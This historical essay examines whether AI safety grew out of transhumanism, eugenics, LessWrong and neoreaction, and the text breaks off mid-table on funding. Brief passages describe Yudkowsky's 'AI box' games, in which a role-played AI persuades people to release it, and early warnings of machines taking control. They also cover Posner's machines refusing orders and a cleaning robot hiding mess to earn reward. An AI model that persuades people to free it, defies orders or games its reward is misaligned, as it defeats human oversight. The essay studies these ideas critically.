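That essay, Huxley's *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted 2015), is five pages long. Huxley compared humanity to someone suddenly made "managing director of the biggest business of all", the business of evolution, without asking for the job. Most of his proposals sound harmless, such as better education, more beautiful towns, and research into how ordinary people could have spiritual experiences. He never used the word "eugenics", but he did write that "quality of people, not mere quantity" should be the aim, a phrase familiar to anyone who knew his other work. He also called for a policy to stop population growth from ruining hopes of a better world.

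The historian Ingrid Dunér's *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (2025) is the fullest study of the connection. She shows that Huxley worked on his new "belief-system" for decades and built it from evolutionary biology, religion, eugenics and the interwar enthusiasm for government by experts. He may not have coined the word "transhumanism". *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016) dates his first use of it to a 1951 lecture, and notes that two other scholars have suggested he had read it in the work of W. D. Lighthall, a Canadian essayist who used it in 1940.

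The first link is well established, but Huxley's views on eugenics changed over his life. In the 1920s he called it a travesty to associate eugenics with state control by "eugenic policemen". In the 1930s he wanted a scientific elite to plan society and supported some eugenic laws. Dunér finds that the eugenics in his later transhumanism was not based on race and did not necessarily involve coercion. The historian Paul Weindling is more critical, and suggests that Huxley kept eugenics looking humane after the Second World War by tying it to human rights. Dunér thinks this charge has some merit but does not fully accept it.

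### What the Extropians took from him

Max More, who founded the Extropian movement, denies that Huxley was its source. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* he dates his own definition of transhumanism to 1990, and he has said that the movement coined the word independently, years before Huxley's use of it came to light. His wife, the artist Natasha Vita-More, has called the connection a "misconception".

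Dunér found that a 1991 glossary of futuristic words in More's magazine, Extropy, credited "transhuman" to Huxley, who had not coined it, and "transhumanism" to More, although Huxley had used that word in a lecture forty years earlier. A new list in 1993 defined "transhuman" in more biological terms and no longer included Huxley's name. Dunér suggests that the reference may have brought transhumanism uncomfortably close to eugenics, or that More may not have realised that Huxley had ever discussed altering people in such a concrete, scientific way.

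Huxley's ideas also reached the Extropians through other writers. More's 1990 reading list included Albert Rosenfeld's *Prolongevity II*, a book on life extension that mentions "Sir Julian Huxley's 'trans-humans'", and a book by the economist Julian Simon that cites Huxley's work on evolution.

More must therefore have come across Huxley's name by 1991, but there is little sign that Extropians studied him. In April 1998, ten years after the magazine began, Thom Quinn asked the mailing list, in a post titled *The first transhumanist*, whether anyone was familiar with Huxley's writing. Quinn misremembered the key word as "transhumance". *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), Bostrom's survey of the movement's ancestors, quotes the most famous passage of the 1957 essay but attributes it to a book Huxley had published thirty years earlier. Other scholars have repeated the mistake, so it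 proves little about Bostrom, but it is weak evidence that transhumanists did not treat the essay as their founding text.

The argument that transhumanists took more than a word from Huxley rests on shared ideas. Dunér points out that Huxley and the later transhumanists both saw human beings as an unfinished species, thought evolution was speeding up, and wanted people to take conscious control of it. Huxley described the evolution of mind as "anti-entropic" in the 1960s, and More later built a philosophy on "extropy", which he used to mean the opposite of entropy. But Dunér warns that similarity does not establish a connection, and she agrees with another historian that the wider trends would most likely have taken the same course if Huxley had never coined the term.

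Critics who want to show that transhumanists knowingly built on a eugenicist's work might do better to cite a different predecessor, the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane. Bostrom, himself a transhumanist, credits Haldane with starting the tradition. Haldane's *Daedalus* (1923) was a bestseller that imagined a society using genetics to make people taller, healthier and smarter. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of debates about biotechnology, names Haldane, Huxley and the geneticist Hermann Muller as prominent proponents of eugenics.

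The biggest change between the generations was in who would make the decisions. Huxley thought about the species, while the Extropians of the 1990s were libertarians who thought about the individual customer, and their magazine opposed anything that looked like central planning. Dunér considers it wrong to equate transhumanism with early twentieth-century eugenics, but she thinks an impulse survived. Her best example pairs Herbert Brewer, a eugenicist who argued in 1935 that parents would feel closer to a child they had chosen by eugenic insemination, with Bostrom, who speculated in 2003 that some parents might find an enhanced child easier to love. The two ideas are clearly similar, but Bostrom could have had his without ever hearing of Brewer.

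### The Extropians list and the Singularity Institute

The record becomes much clearer after the Extropians. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. Its email list brought together people interested in life extension, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), nanotechnology and AI. Bostrom writes that many people first met transhumanist views there in the mid-1990s. The more thoughtful regulars he names include Robin Hanson, who became an economist, and Anders Sandberg, who later worked with Bostrom at Oxford. Yudkowsky joined the discussions as a teenager.

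Some transhumanists disliked the politics of this scene. James Hughes, who years later criticized the TESCREAL acronym, made a criticism similar to Gebru and Torres's in IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*. He wrote that much of the movement's early politics was the product of "elitist, male, American libertarianism", and he thought this left it with little to offer people who worried about equality or safety.

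Yudkowsky's early writing is about reaching smarter-than-human intelligence quickly. In *Staring into the Singularity*, which he first posted in 1996, he argued that humanity's sole responsibility was to produce something smarter than itself, because it would be better able to solve the remaining problems. By 2000 he had drafted a plan for doing this as soon as possible. That July he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, a secondary source that takes the wording from tax filings, the institute gave its main purpose from 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It changed this in 2007, as its mission moved towards reducing the risk from unfriendly AI.

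The organisation that did most to spread the fear of AGI began as an attempt to build it. People often describe this as a reversal, and over the whole period it was one, but the word "Friendly" in the old mission suggests that the change was gradual. Yudkowsky published a long document called *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001. In 2002 he ran two "AI box" experiments, in which he played a captive AI and tried to talk another person into releasing it. Both people let him out, as did a third in 2005. The 2002 games show that he was worrying about control five years before the mission changed, though three games cannot show what a real system would do.

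Yudkowsky explained the change in autobiographical posts from 2008. He wrote that he had once assumed a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. When he stopped believing this, he began to think that building such a mind quickly would kill everyone.

This history supports Gebru and Torres's claim that the hope of utopia and the fear of extinction share an origin. But it fits poorly with the idea that talk of safety is a cover for building AGI, at least in Yudkowsky's case, since he gave up trying to build AGI as his fear increased.

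Yudkowsky also shaped how the field framed the problem. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, the ecologist Salvador Pueyo (2018) argues that later writers, including Bostrom, followed Yudkowsky's 2001 document in asking whether the first superintelligence would be friendly or hostile. In his view, this led them to treat the danger as a technical failure to program the right goals and to take the surrounding economy for granted. Pueyo imagines an economy in which engineers have solved the technical problem and AI systems serve firms that compete to grow, and he concludes that most people might still end up worse off or dead. His account is useful evidence because he takes superintelligence seriously but rejects the politics of most people who write about it. If he is right, Yudkowsky influenced which questions later researchers treated as part of their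 subject.

### Bostrom, Oxford and LessWrong

Bostrom took a more academic route. In 1998 he and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which they hoped would make transhumanism respectable and rid it of what Bostrom called the "cultishness" that critics saw in earlier groups. In 2003 he published his thought experiment about an AI that pursues its goal of making paperclips at the expense of everything else. He was still working on transhumanism when he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, the year his history of the movement appeared. Dunér notes that his post fulfilled a wish of Huxley's, who in 1971 had called for a professorship "in the exploration of the future".

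In November 2006 Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias, and Yudkowsky became one of its main writers. His posts became the core of LessWrong, which opened in 2009. Hanson, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who helped shape AI safety's early institutions, had taken part in the same mailing list in the 1990s. Nobody disputes this, and Bostrom described parts of this history in print long before the critics did.

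It is less certain how long the connection lasted. Timelines Wiki describes AI safety as closely tied to transhumanism between 2000 and 2012, and as separating from it over the next ten years. In 2013 the Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It sold the "Singularity" brand to Singularity University, a business devoted to an optimistic view of the same future. The new name shows that MIRI's leaders thought the old one was a liability, but it is poor evidence that their beliefs had changed.

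### Thiel, Tallinn and the AI companies

Timelines Wiki names Thiel and Tallinn as the key funders of the early field. Thiel, whose venture fund also backed a start-up run by the anti-democratic blogger Curtis Yarvin, appears to have stopped giving to AI safety after 2015. Tallinn continued and became one of the field's largest donors. He has said in interviews that he came to the subject by reading Yudkowsky's essays and then arranging to meet him. This is unusually strong evidence of influence, because Tallinn describes what changed his mind and went on to spend a great deal of his own money on AI safety.

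Money and introductions also connect this circle to the companies. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had earlier suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel as a book title. According to journalists, Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis met Thiel in 2010 through the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, and Thiel became one of DeepMind's first investors. The conference's organizers feared AGI, but the introduction helped DeepMind fund one of the first serious attempts to build it.

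In a February 2023 Twitter post, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and had helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone respectable would discuss AGI. He was partly teasing, since he added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. Yudkowsky would not take this as a compliment, because he had written in 2021 that the launch of OpenAI badly damaged humanity's chances of survival.

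These facts support Gebru and Torres's claim that people from the TESCREAL bundle helped to start the AGI race, but they are weaker evidence about why the founders joined it. Hassabis had designed computer games and taken a doctorate in neuroscience before he met Thiel, so he already had the ambition and needed an investor. Altman credits Yudkowsky with drawing his attention to AGI, but did the opposite of what Yudkowsky advised.

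### Turing, Wiener and Good

The fear of uncontrollable machines is much older than the Extropians. According to Timelines Wiki, the novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that intelligent machines might replace humans as the dominant form of life. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing mentioned Butler and said that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and that we should expect them to take control at some stage.

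Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, came closest to the modern version of the alignment problem. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he warned that if we give a machine a purpose and cannot interfere once it has started, we had better be sure the purpose is the one we really want. His warning applies even if the machine is neither conscious nor hostile.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described an "intelligence explosion". A machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual task could also design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the first such machine the last invention people would have to make, as long as it was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it. Bostrom quoted this sentence in his history of transhumanism but left out the proviso. He knew of the danger,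 having published the paperclip example two years earlier, but without the proviso Good's conditional hope reads more like a prediction.

The genealogy has difficulty accounting for these writers. Good's article, written 23 years before the first issue of Extropy, has both halves of what Gebru and Torres call an eschatology, because it opens by claiming that humanity's survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. A critic could reply that Good's discipline, statistics, owes a good deal to Galton and his followers, but the same reasoning would trace nearly every modern science back to eugenics.

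However, crediting Wiener with founding AI safety would overlook the role of the mailing list. The link to Wiener is weak for the same reason as the link to Huxley, because each man stated an idea early and later believers adopted him as a predecessor. Timelines Wiki records that in 2013 Jonah Sinick noted the similarity between Wiener's article and Yudkowsky's thinking. MIRI published a list of earlier work on the subject that same year, when the institute was 13 years old. Good's influence is easier to establish. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised his idea of an intelligence explosion in a 1993 essay on the singularity, and transhumanists read and quoted both men. Good is therefore a predecessor of the TESCREAL bundle as well as a figure in the mainstream history of computing.

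### Stuart Russell and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is often the first example people give of a safety researcher from outside the rationalist community. He has a good claim to independence, because he and Norvig used the first edition of their textbook, in 1995, to ask what would happen if AI researchers succeeded. Yudkowsky was then a teenager and had not yet published anything on the subject.

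The textbook's third edition, published in 2009, discussed Yudkowsky's work on friendly AI. In 2016 Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe defended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* against a sceptical colleague. They wrote, in a passage that Timelines Wiki quotes, that Wiener had stated the problem clearly in 1960 "and we still have not solved it". So Russell probably reached the question by himself, but he was reading the rationalists and arguing on their side by the time he became a public voice for AI safety.

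*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, is a harder case. The paper helped turn AI safety into ordinary machine-learning research, and its main example is a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because it was never told to avoid doing so. If it is rewarded for not seeing mess, it might hide a mess instead of cleaning it up. Its owner cannot check every job, so it has to learn from occasional feedback. It should experiment with mopping techniques without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Habits it learned in an office could be dangerous in a factory.

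None of this requires superintelligence, and Amodei and his colleagues wrote that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios. They connected their work to an older engineering tradition, citing a project to verify mathematically that an aircraft collision-avoidance system works. They also mentioned MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, but described MIRI's work as more philosophical, with little attention to modern machine learning.

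The acknowledgements in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" show its connections to rationalists and effective altruists more clearly than its citations do. Amodei and his colleagues thanked Toby Ord, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and a researcher at MIRI for discussions and comments. Paul Christiano, one of the six authors, had written for LessWrong, and a grant from the Future of Life Institute paid for some of his work on the paper. These researchers obviously knew the rationalists and effective altruists, and some of them were friends. They seem to have taken from them a sense that the subject was important, but an engineer could understand and test the problems in the paper without having heard of the singularity.

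### Contact, citation and motive

A mailing-list archive can show that two people were in the same conversation. A citation can show that an author knew of a book, though people also cite books they have not read and omit ones that embarrass them. A payment shows that a donor thought something was worth funding. None of these records can show that the contact caused a person's belief. A historian who wants to claim that needs more evidence, such as Tallinn's account of his own change of mind.

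It also helps to look at people who had the contact without coming to share the belief, and Hanson is the obvious example. He was on the Extropians list, started the blog where Yudkowsky became well known, and debated him there at length in late 2008 about whether a single AI could suddenly leap ahead of the rest of the world. Few people have had more exposure to Yudkowsky's arguments, and Hanson still thought a sudden leap was unlikely.

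Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, discussed the risks of AGI at some length in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. According to Timelines Wiki, MIRI later reviewed his analysis and judged it to be apparently independent of the "Bostrom-Yudkowsky tradition". MIRI would have had more reason to claim him as a follower, so its judgement deserves some weight. But Posner feared something slightly different from Bostrom: machines that become self-aware, reconsider their goals and refuse to take orders from "a dumber species". Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps pursuing the goal that people gave it, without ever reconsidering it. Most safety researchers now work on this second problem, which they mostly learned about from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, although Wiener had published the core of it in 1960.

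## Neoreaction and race science on LessWrong

Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias gave Yudkowsky his first large audience. It also attracted Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who was then founding the movement now called neoreaction. Yarvin, writing as Mencius Moldbug, started his own blog in April 2007, five months after Hanson's opened, and argued in Hanson's comment section.

Yarvin thinks that democracy has failed and that universities and the press, which he calls "the Cathedral", hold the real power in the United States. He would replace elected governments with states run like companies, under a chief executive whom voters could not remove. Neoreactionaries also reject equality as an ideal. Many of them believe in "human biodiversity", a euphemism for the claim that races differ genetically in traits such as intelligence.

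Neoreaction is not one of the seven movements in the TESCREAL acronym, and Gebru and Torres's argument doesn't depend on it. They base their case on eugenics and on racist statements by prominent members of those movements. Other writers had already connected neoreaction to the rationalists. Klint Finley did so in TechCrunch in November 2013, and Elizabeth Sandifer discussed Yarvin and Yudkowsky together in the book *Neoreaction a Basilisk* (2017). In The New Yorker in 2020, Gideon Lewis-Kraus wrote that rationalists had "given safe harbor to some genuinely egregious ideas", including neoreaction and scientific racism.

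The far right also made the connection, and meant it as praise. In 2016 Breitbart wrote that neoreaction had grown by accident out of debates on LessWrong. That account gets the order wrong, because Yarvin's blog was nearly two years old when LessWrong opened.

### Yarvin's argument with Hanson

Yarvin's best-known exchange with Hanson was about futarchy, a form of government Hanson had invented. Under futarchy, citizens would vote on what they wanted the government to achieve, such as a higher score on some measure of national welfare. Betting markets would then determine which policies were most likely to achieve it. Yarvin attacked the idea on his blog in 2009, Hanson replied on his, and the two debated it in person at a conference in California in January 2010.

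Hanson clearly thought Yarvin was worth arguing with. Both doubted that ordinary democratic politics could choose good policies, but Hanson wanted to keep the vote and improve what came after it, while Yarvin wanted one executive with full authority. The debate introduced Yarvin to people who might never have found his blog, but it isn't evidence that Hanson was a neoreactionary.

### Michael Anissimov and More Right

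Michael Anissimov is the clearest example of someone who went from an AI safety organisation to neoreaction. He wrote a transhumanist blog called Accelerating Future and was media director of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. In 2013 he was writing for More Right, a neoreactionary blog named in imitation of LessWrong, where he argued for monarchy and traditional hierarchy.

Finley's TechCrunch article mentioned Anissimov's old job, and Yudkowsky replied in the comments, "We are not part of a neoreactionary conspiracy." He added that LessWrong did not recognise More Right as its offspring or link to it, and that he and his colleagues had always openly favoured the Enlightenment. He said he had not looked into neoreaction further because Scott Alexander's case against it had convinced him.

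Alexander, a psychiatrist, became the community's most popular writer after Yudkowsky. In March 2013 he published a long essay that presented neoreactionary ideas as persuasively as he could. That October he answered them in the "Anti-Reactionary FAQ", which dealt mainly with Yarvin's and Anissimov's claims. Neoreactionaries said that society had been getting worse for centuries and that kings had governed more safely and stably than elected politicians. Alexander checked these claims against the historical record, including wars of succession and crime data, and concluded that most of them were false.

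The FAQ is good evidence that the community's leading writers publicly opposed neoreaction. Its length is also evidence that neoreactionaries were a real presence in the community. One LessWrong user defended such debates, arguing that somebody had to refute a new set of ideas and that outsiders would confuse the two groups anyway because neoreactionaries had borrowed so much of the site's vocabulary.

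Some neoreactionaries found the site unwelcoming. A sympathiser wrote that they had left because LessWrong was a bad place to discuss anything politically incorrect, and blamed the site's motto, "politics is the mind-killer". The motto came from a 2007 post in which Yudkowsky warned that political loyalties make people reason badly.

### What the LessWrong surveys found

Alexander also ran most of the community's early surveys. The 2012 survey received 1,195 responses over 23 days (*2012 Survey Results*, 2012). Its main politics question offered five labels, none of which suited a neoreactionary. Of those who took the survey, 36 per cent chose liberal, 30.3 per cent libertarian, 27.5 per cent socialist, 3 per cent conservative and 0.7 per cent communist. Alexander then asked about politics in two other ways. One included "reactionary" as an answer, and the other produced a much wider range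 of labels, including "Moldbuggian", after Yarvin's pen name.

The table gives the results from 2012 to 2016. The last row comes from *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016), which covers a survey that different organisers ran after many users had left LessWrong for other blogs and forums.

| Survey | Responses | Label | People choosing it | Most popular answers to the same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
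| 2012 | 1,195 | Reactionary | 30 (2.5%) | Progressive 36.3%, libertarian 23.5% |
| 2012, detailed question | 1,195 | Moldbuggian | 19 (1.6%) | Left-libertarian 8.6%, progressive 8.3% |
| 2013 | 1,636 | Reactionary | 40 (2.4%) | Progressive 12.6%, social democrat 9.5% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | Neoreactionary | 29 (1.9%) | Left-libertarian 12.8%, libertarian 10.9% |
| 2016 | 3,083 | Neoreactionary | 28 of 1,515 (1.8%) | Left-libertarian 16.2%, social democrat 15.6% |

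The 2016 figure comes from a table of charitable giving by political label, which may leave out some people who answered the politics question. A lower figure of 0.92 per cent also circulates, which divides the same 28 people by everyone who took the survey. But only about 1,700 respondents answered even the simple question about their interest in politics, so 1.8 per cent is probably closer to the true share.

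Neoreactionaries were a tiny minority in these surveys, as defenders of the community usually point out. Hanson's futarchists outnumbered them in most years, including 2012, when the detailed question showed a margin of 29 to 19. But hardly anyone in the general population had heard of Yarvin in 2012, so a website where one respondent in 40 called themselves a reactionary was unusual. LessWrong also had very few ordinary conservatives. On the question that offered both labels that year, 30 people chose "reactionary" and 24 chose "conservative".

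The wording of the questions may have inflated the numbers. *SSC Survey*, the form for one edition of the readers' survey on Alexander's own blog, used political descriptions "meant to match the ones on the LW survey" and asked separately whether readers identified as neoreactionaries. For some years, the blog's surveys gave Singapore as the example of a neoreactionary state. Alexander came to suspect that this attracted people who simply admired Singapore, and in 2022 he replaced the example with the writings of Curtis Yarvin. The share choosing the label then fell by more than half.

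Other problems could have made the numbers too low. The survey was voluntary, and Alexander wrote in *2012 Survey Results* that some people who built their lives around the community never took it. He thought he had reached only a small sample of the community. About half of the respondents were lurkers, who read the site without writing anything.

A headcount also doesn't measure how much each group wrote. Suppose all 30 reactionaries in 2012 were among the roughly 600 respondents who wrote on the site, and each wrote ten times as much as the average for the others. They would have produced about a third of what the 600 wrote. Nobody has shown that this happened, but someone who remembers neoreactionaries as a constant presence in the comments could be right even though the surveys found so few.

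Alexander's surveys asked people which blog had led them to LessWrong. Three people named Anissimov's Accelerating Future in each of 2012 and 2013. The 2013 results list every site that two or more people named, and Yarvin's blog is not among them. So Yarvin was not an important recruiter for LessWrong, although his readers could still have come by other routes. The surveys cannot show how many readers went from LessWrong to these blogs.

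Survey participation collapsed after 2016. About 300 people took the next survey and about 550 took a later one, so the older figures are the best available for the period when neoreaction was most visible on LessWrong.

### Support for human biodiversity

Critics have a better case if they look at respondents' views rather than at how many called themselves neoreactionaries. In 2014 Alexander asked respondents to rate political ideas from 1 (bad) to 5 (great). The 1,321 who rated human biodiversity gave it an average of 2.93, just below the midpoint, but at least a quarter of them, or at least 330 people, gave it a 4 or a 5. That is more than ten times as many as called themselves neoreactionaries. The 2013 results were similar. Some respondents may have taken the phrase to mean only that genes affect how people turn out, but most regular readers of these blogs would have known what it referred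 to.

Respondents rated human biodiversity below immigration and feminism, which averaged 4 and 3.67 on the same scale, and people who rated feminism highly tended to rate human biodiversity low. Still, many people on a supposedly left-leaning site were open to race science, and the site had few Black members to argue with them. In 2012, eight of 1,195 respondents were Black, and nearly 85 per cent were white and non-Hispanic.

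In 2016 the organisers asked about something closer to what Gebru and Torres call second-wave eugenics. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* reports that 67.8 per cent of those who answered would have their own child genetically modified for improvement, and about 74 per cent had a positive or mostly positive opinion of other parents doing so. The organisers gave higher intelligence and a lower risk of schizophrenia as examples, which mixes enhancement with the prevention of illness. They also asked about parents' choices and did not mention race or state control. Still, the answers show that enthusiasm for enhancement was a majority opinion and went well beyond a few transhumanist philosophers.

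Surveys like these are a safer guide to members' opinions than famous posts. Yudkowsky, for example, chose the torture of one person over specks in many people's eyes, but when Alexander asked about this choice in 2012, 435 respondents preferred the specks and 261 chose the torture.

### Scott Alexander's emails

Alexander's private opinions were more sympathetic to neoreaction than the FAQ suggested. In February 2021 Topher Brennan, a former LessWrong writer (not the Ozy Brennan who criticised the acronym), published an email that Alexander had sent him in February 2014. Alexander, who asked Brennan never to tell anyone, wrote that human biodiversity was "probably partially correct". He thought most neoreactionary writing was worthless but a few of its insights were valuable, and he hoped to spread those.

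The email came four months after the FAQ. Someone can consistently reject monarchy and think that neoreactionaries are right about some things, but readers of the FAQ could not have known that its author partly agreed with them about race. This is good evidence for the critics' claim that the community's public record understates how seriously its leading members took race science.

Brennan released the email a few days after The New York Times published a long article on Alexander's blog. The article said that Alexander had aligned himself with Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve* (1994), a book that discussed genetic explanations for racial differences in IQ. Alexander replied that the newspaper had misrepresented him. In the post it cited, he had agreed with Murray that some poor people could not be retrained for better jobs and that a guaranteed basic income would help them.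 The post was not about race, so he was right on that point. But he published his reply before Brennan released the email, so it didn't address the email.

In January 2025 Alexander published an essay defending the national IQ estimates of Richard Lynn, a psychologist whom critics regard as a racist and whose data many researchers reject. Alexander argued that very low average scores in poor countries were plausible, and that bad nutrition, disease and lack of schooling could help explain them. People who attribute all such differences to environment could accept that argument, but the essay shows that his interest in the subject lasted well beyond 2014.

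### Nick Bostrom's email and apology

Bostrom's email predates LessWrong. As a graduate student in 1996, he wrote to the Extropians list that Black people were "more stupid" than white people, and said that he liked this sentence and believed it. He was discussing how blunt wording offends people, and he used a racial slur as an example.

Bostrom published the email himself in January 2023 because he had heard someone was searching the list's archives for embarrassing material. In his accompanying apology, he called the email disgusting, said it did not represent his views "then or now", and pointed out that he had apologised on the list within a day of sending it. He also said he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the term.

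Bostrom wrote in his apology that the question of whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups was not his area, and that he would leave it to people who knew more. Critics thought that, having once asserted such a difference, he should have rejected it outright. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words. Oxford University investigated and told him, in a letter he later posted on his website, that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

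The email matters to Gebru and Torres's argument because its author helped found AI safety and sent it to the mailing list where several of the field's founders met. It shows that a member could say such a thing there in 1996, but it is much weaker evidence about the people who joined the field decades later. Most of them had never read the list and learned about the email from the news.

### The conference at Lighthaven

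In June 2024 The Guardian reported on Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley run as a conference venue by Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind LessWrong. Administrators of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, were trying to recover about US$5 million that they said had helped to pay for it. The newspaper also described Manifest, a conference on prediction markets just held there. Its guests included Jonathan Anomaly, a philosopher who has called himself a liberal eugenicist, and Richard Hanania, who once wrote racist articles under a pseudonym and has since disavowed them.

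Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, disputed the article's accuracy. Lightcone had rented out the venue, and Manifold, a prediction-market company, had organised the conference. Austin Chen, a Manifold co-founder, responded on the Effective Altruism Forum that the organisers chose guests they found interesting for reasons other than their views on race. That explains each invitation, but it doesn't quite answer the complaint that the organisers found so many people known for such views interesting. One attendee wrote on the same forum that they felt uneasy about how often conversations turned to race and eugenics.

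The report supports the critics' charge of tolerance, since ten years after Alexander's email some organisers close to the community still saw no reason to keep these speakers away. But Manifest was about forecasting, and AI safety was only one of many topics there. Other effective altruists publicly objected to the guest list, so the organisers' judgement does not represent the whole community's.

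### Peter Thiel's support for Yarvin

Peter Thiel is the most direct financial link between neoreaction and early AI safety. He donated to the Singularity Institute, and his venture fund invested in Tlon, the software company that Yarvin co-founded in 2013. In private emails that BuzzFeed News published in 2017, Yarvin claimed to have been "coaching" Thiel on politics and called him "fully enlightened", though he had an obvious reason to exaggerate his influence over a billionaire. Thiel told The Atlantic in 2023 that he did not think Yarvin's programme would work and that the result would resemble Xi Jinping's China or Vladimir Putin's Russia.

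The two payments show what interested Thiel, but not that money or ideas passed between the people he paid. Yarvin became influential mostly through Thiel's circle and Republican politics. J. D. Vance, now the US vice-president, worked for Thiel before entering politics and cited Yarvin in a 2021 podcast interview. Thiel did not need LessWrong to find Yarvin, so Yarvin would probably have reached these people without it.

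### Whether any of this shaped AI safety

Neoreactionaries were present around LessWrong, and for a few years they somewhat influenced what its members argued about. Evidence that they contributed anything to AI safety is much harder to find. Anissimov came closest because he worked for the Singularity Institute, but his job was publicity. Yarvin rejects the field's main concern and wrote an essay called "There Is No AI Risk".

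Yudkowsky's political proposal for AI is nearly the opposite of Yarvin's idea of handing a country to a chief executive. In 2004, three years before Yarvin started his blog, Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligent system should act on what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more and had thought longer. He called this "coherent extrapolated volition", and he meant it to count everyone and give its programmers no special say. One can still doubt that anybody could build such a system, or that a small group in California should be designing it.

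Neoreaction's influence is clearer among people who oppose AI safety. Nick Land, the British philosopher who named the movement the "Dark Enlightenment", has long welcomed the prospect of technology escaping human control. Marc Andreessen listed Land among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism in his 2023 manifesto, which attacks attempts to slow AI down. Torres would also place Andreessen in the TESCREAL family, so this links neoreaction to the wider bundle but not to the part that works on safety.

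The 2014 survey allows a rough test of whether race science and concern about AI went together, because respondents also rated MIRI's mission. The organisers published a long list of correlations between answers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Support for MIRI's mission correlated at 0.29 with belief that someone now alive would reach the age of 1,000, and at 0.22 with belief that cryonics would work. The list includes correlations down to about 0.1 but none between MIRI's mission and human biodiversity, so any relationship between them was probably very weak.

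These results support one part of Gebru and Torres's case and weaken another. Respondents who shared the old transhumanist hopes were somewhat more likely to support work on AI risk, as one would expect if the bundle were partly a shared worldview. Those who liked race science were not noticeably more likely to support that work. However, the respondents were readers of a website, and few were AI safety researchers.

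The interest in IQ could also have subtly shaped ideas about superintelligence. Much early writing on the subject treats intelligence as a single quantity that a machine could have more of than any person, and writers who admired IQ tests may have found this natural. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered selecting embryos for intelligence as one possible route to smarter-than-human minds. Critics can also cite a well-known 2023 paper in which Microsoft researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. The researchers took their definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 academics signed in 1994, during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, to defend mainstream IQ research.

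This is a fair reason to examine the concept, and some safety researchers do think that a single scale is misleading. But the Microsoft paper was about capabilities, and the definition it borrowed covers reasoning, planning and learning from experience and does not mention race. Many of the dangers that safety researchers study also do not require a single scale of intelligence. For example, the cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" might hide a mess whether or not its intelligence could be measured on such a scale.

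## Who funds and staffs AI safety today

In 2013 AI safety was so small that the biographies of a few founders could cover most of it. More than a thousand people now work on it full-time, and several governments fund some of that work. If the field still belongs to the movements it came from, that should show in who funds and staffs it.

### A dataset of 323 events

The most detailed attempt to measure the change is a dataset that a LessWrong user posted in 2026. It covers 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, involving 129 people and organisations. An event can be a paper, a grant, a law, a public statement or the founding of an institute. The author recorded a source and a confidence level for each, and sorted them into 18 lines of work.

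From 2005 to 2013, 67 per cent of events were classed as foundations and strategy, which includes philosophical work on humanity's long-term future and MIRI's mathematical theory of idealised agents. From 2024 to 2026 that share was 6 per cent, while technical work, such as testing models and studying their inner workings, had reached about 60 per cent. The share of events with researchers behind them fell from 56 to 29 per cent, while government bodies' share rose from zero to 24 per cent and companies' share reached 26 per cent.

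The 67 per cent is six of the nine events in the first period, and the 6 per cent is about five of the 82 events in the last period that were not payments. By this count, the older kind of work has hardly shrunk, while the rest of the field has grown. But of the two organisations best known for that older work, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, and MIRI gave up most of its research that year to campaign against building superintelligence.

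Some of the apparent growth in these counts is just better record-keeping, because the author searched original sources in detail for recent years but relied more on retrospectives for the early ones. The author also publishes inside the community and took many of the new organisations from a list on the Effective Altruism Forum. The counts could easily omit an engineering group that has never posted there, which would make the field look more closely tied to effective altruism than it is.

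The dataset's 2005 start also leaves out the Extropians list and the years when Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence as fast as possible. It dates MIRI to 2005, when its author says MIRI turned to AI risk, although Yudkowsky founded it in 2000. Gebru and Torres's history is mostly about those missing years, so the dataset can't be used to test it. Including those years would probably make the later shift look bigger, since early transhumanists wrote a lot of philosophy and ran no tests on language models.

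A more serious limit is that the author classified events by subject and type of organisation. Suppose a philosophy graduate who grew up reading LessWrong now tests chatbots for a government. Her work would count as a move away from philosophy and towards the state, even if her beliefs stayed the same. To find out whether the same network still runs the field, one has to look at who funds it and whom they hire.

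### Where the money comes from

The dataset's itemised grants add up to about US$764 million. The table groups them by funder.

| Funder | Itemised grants (US$ million) |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | 177 |
| UK AI Security Institute and its predecessors | 159 |
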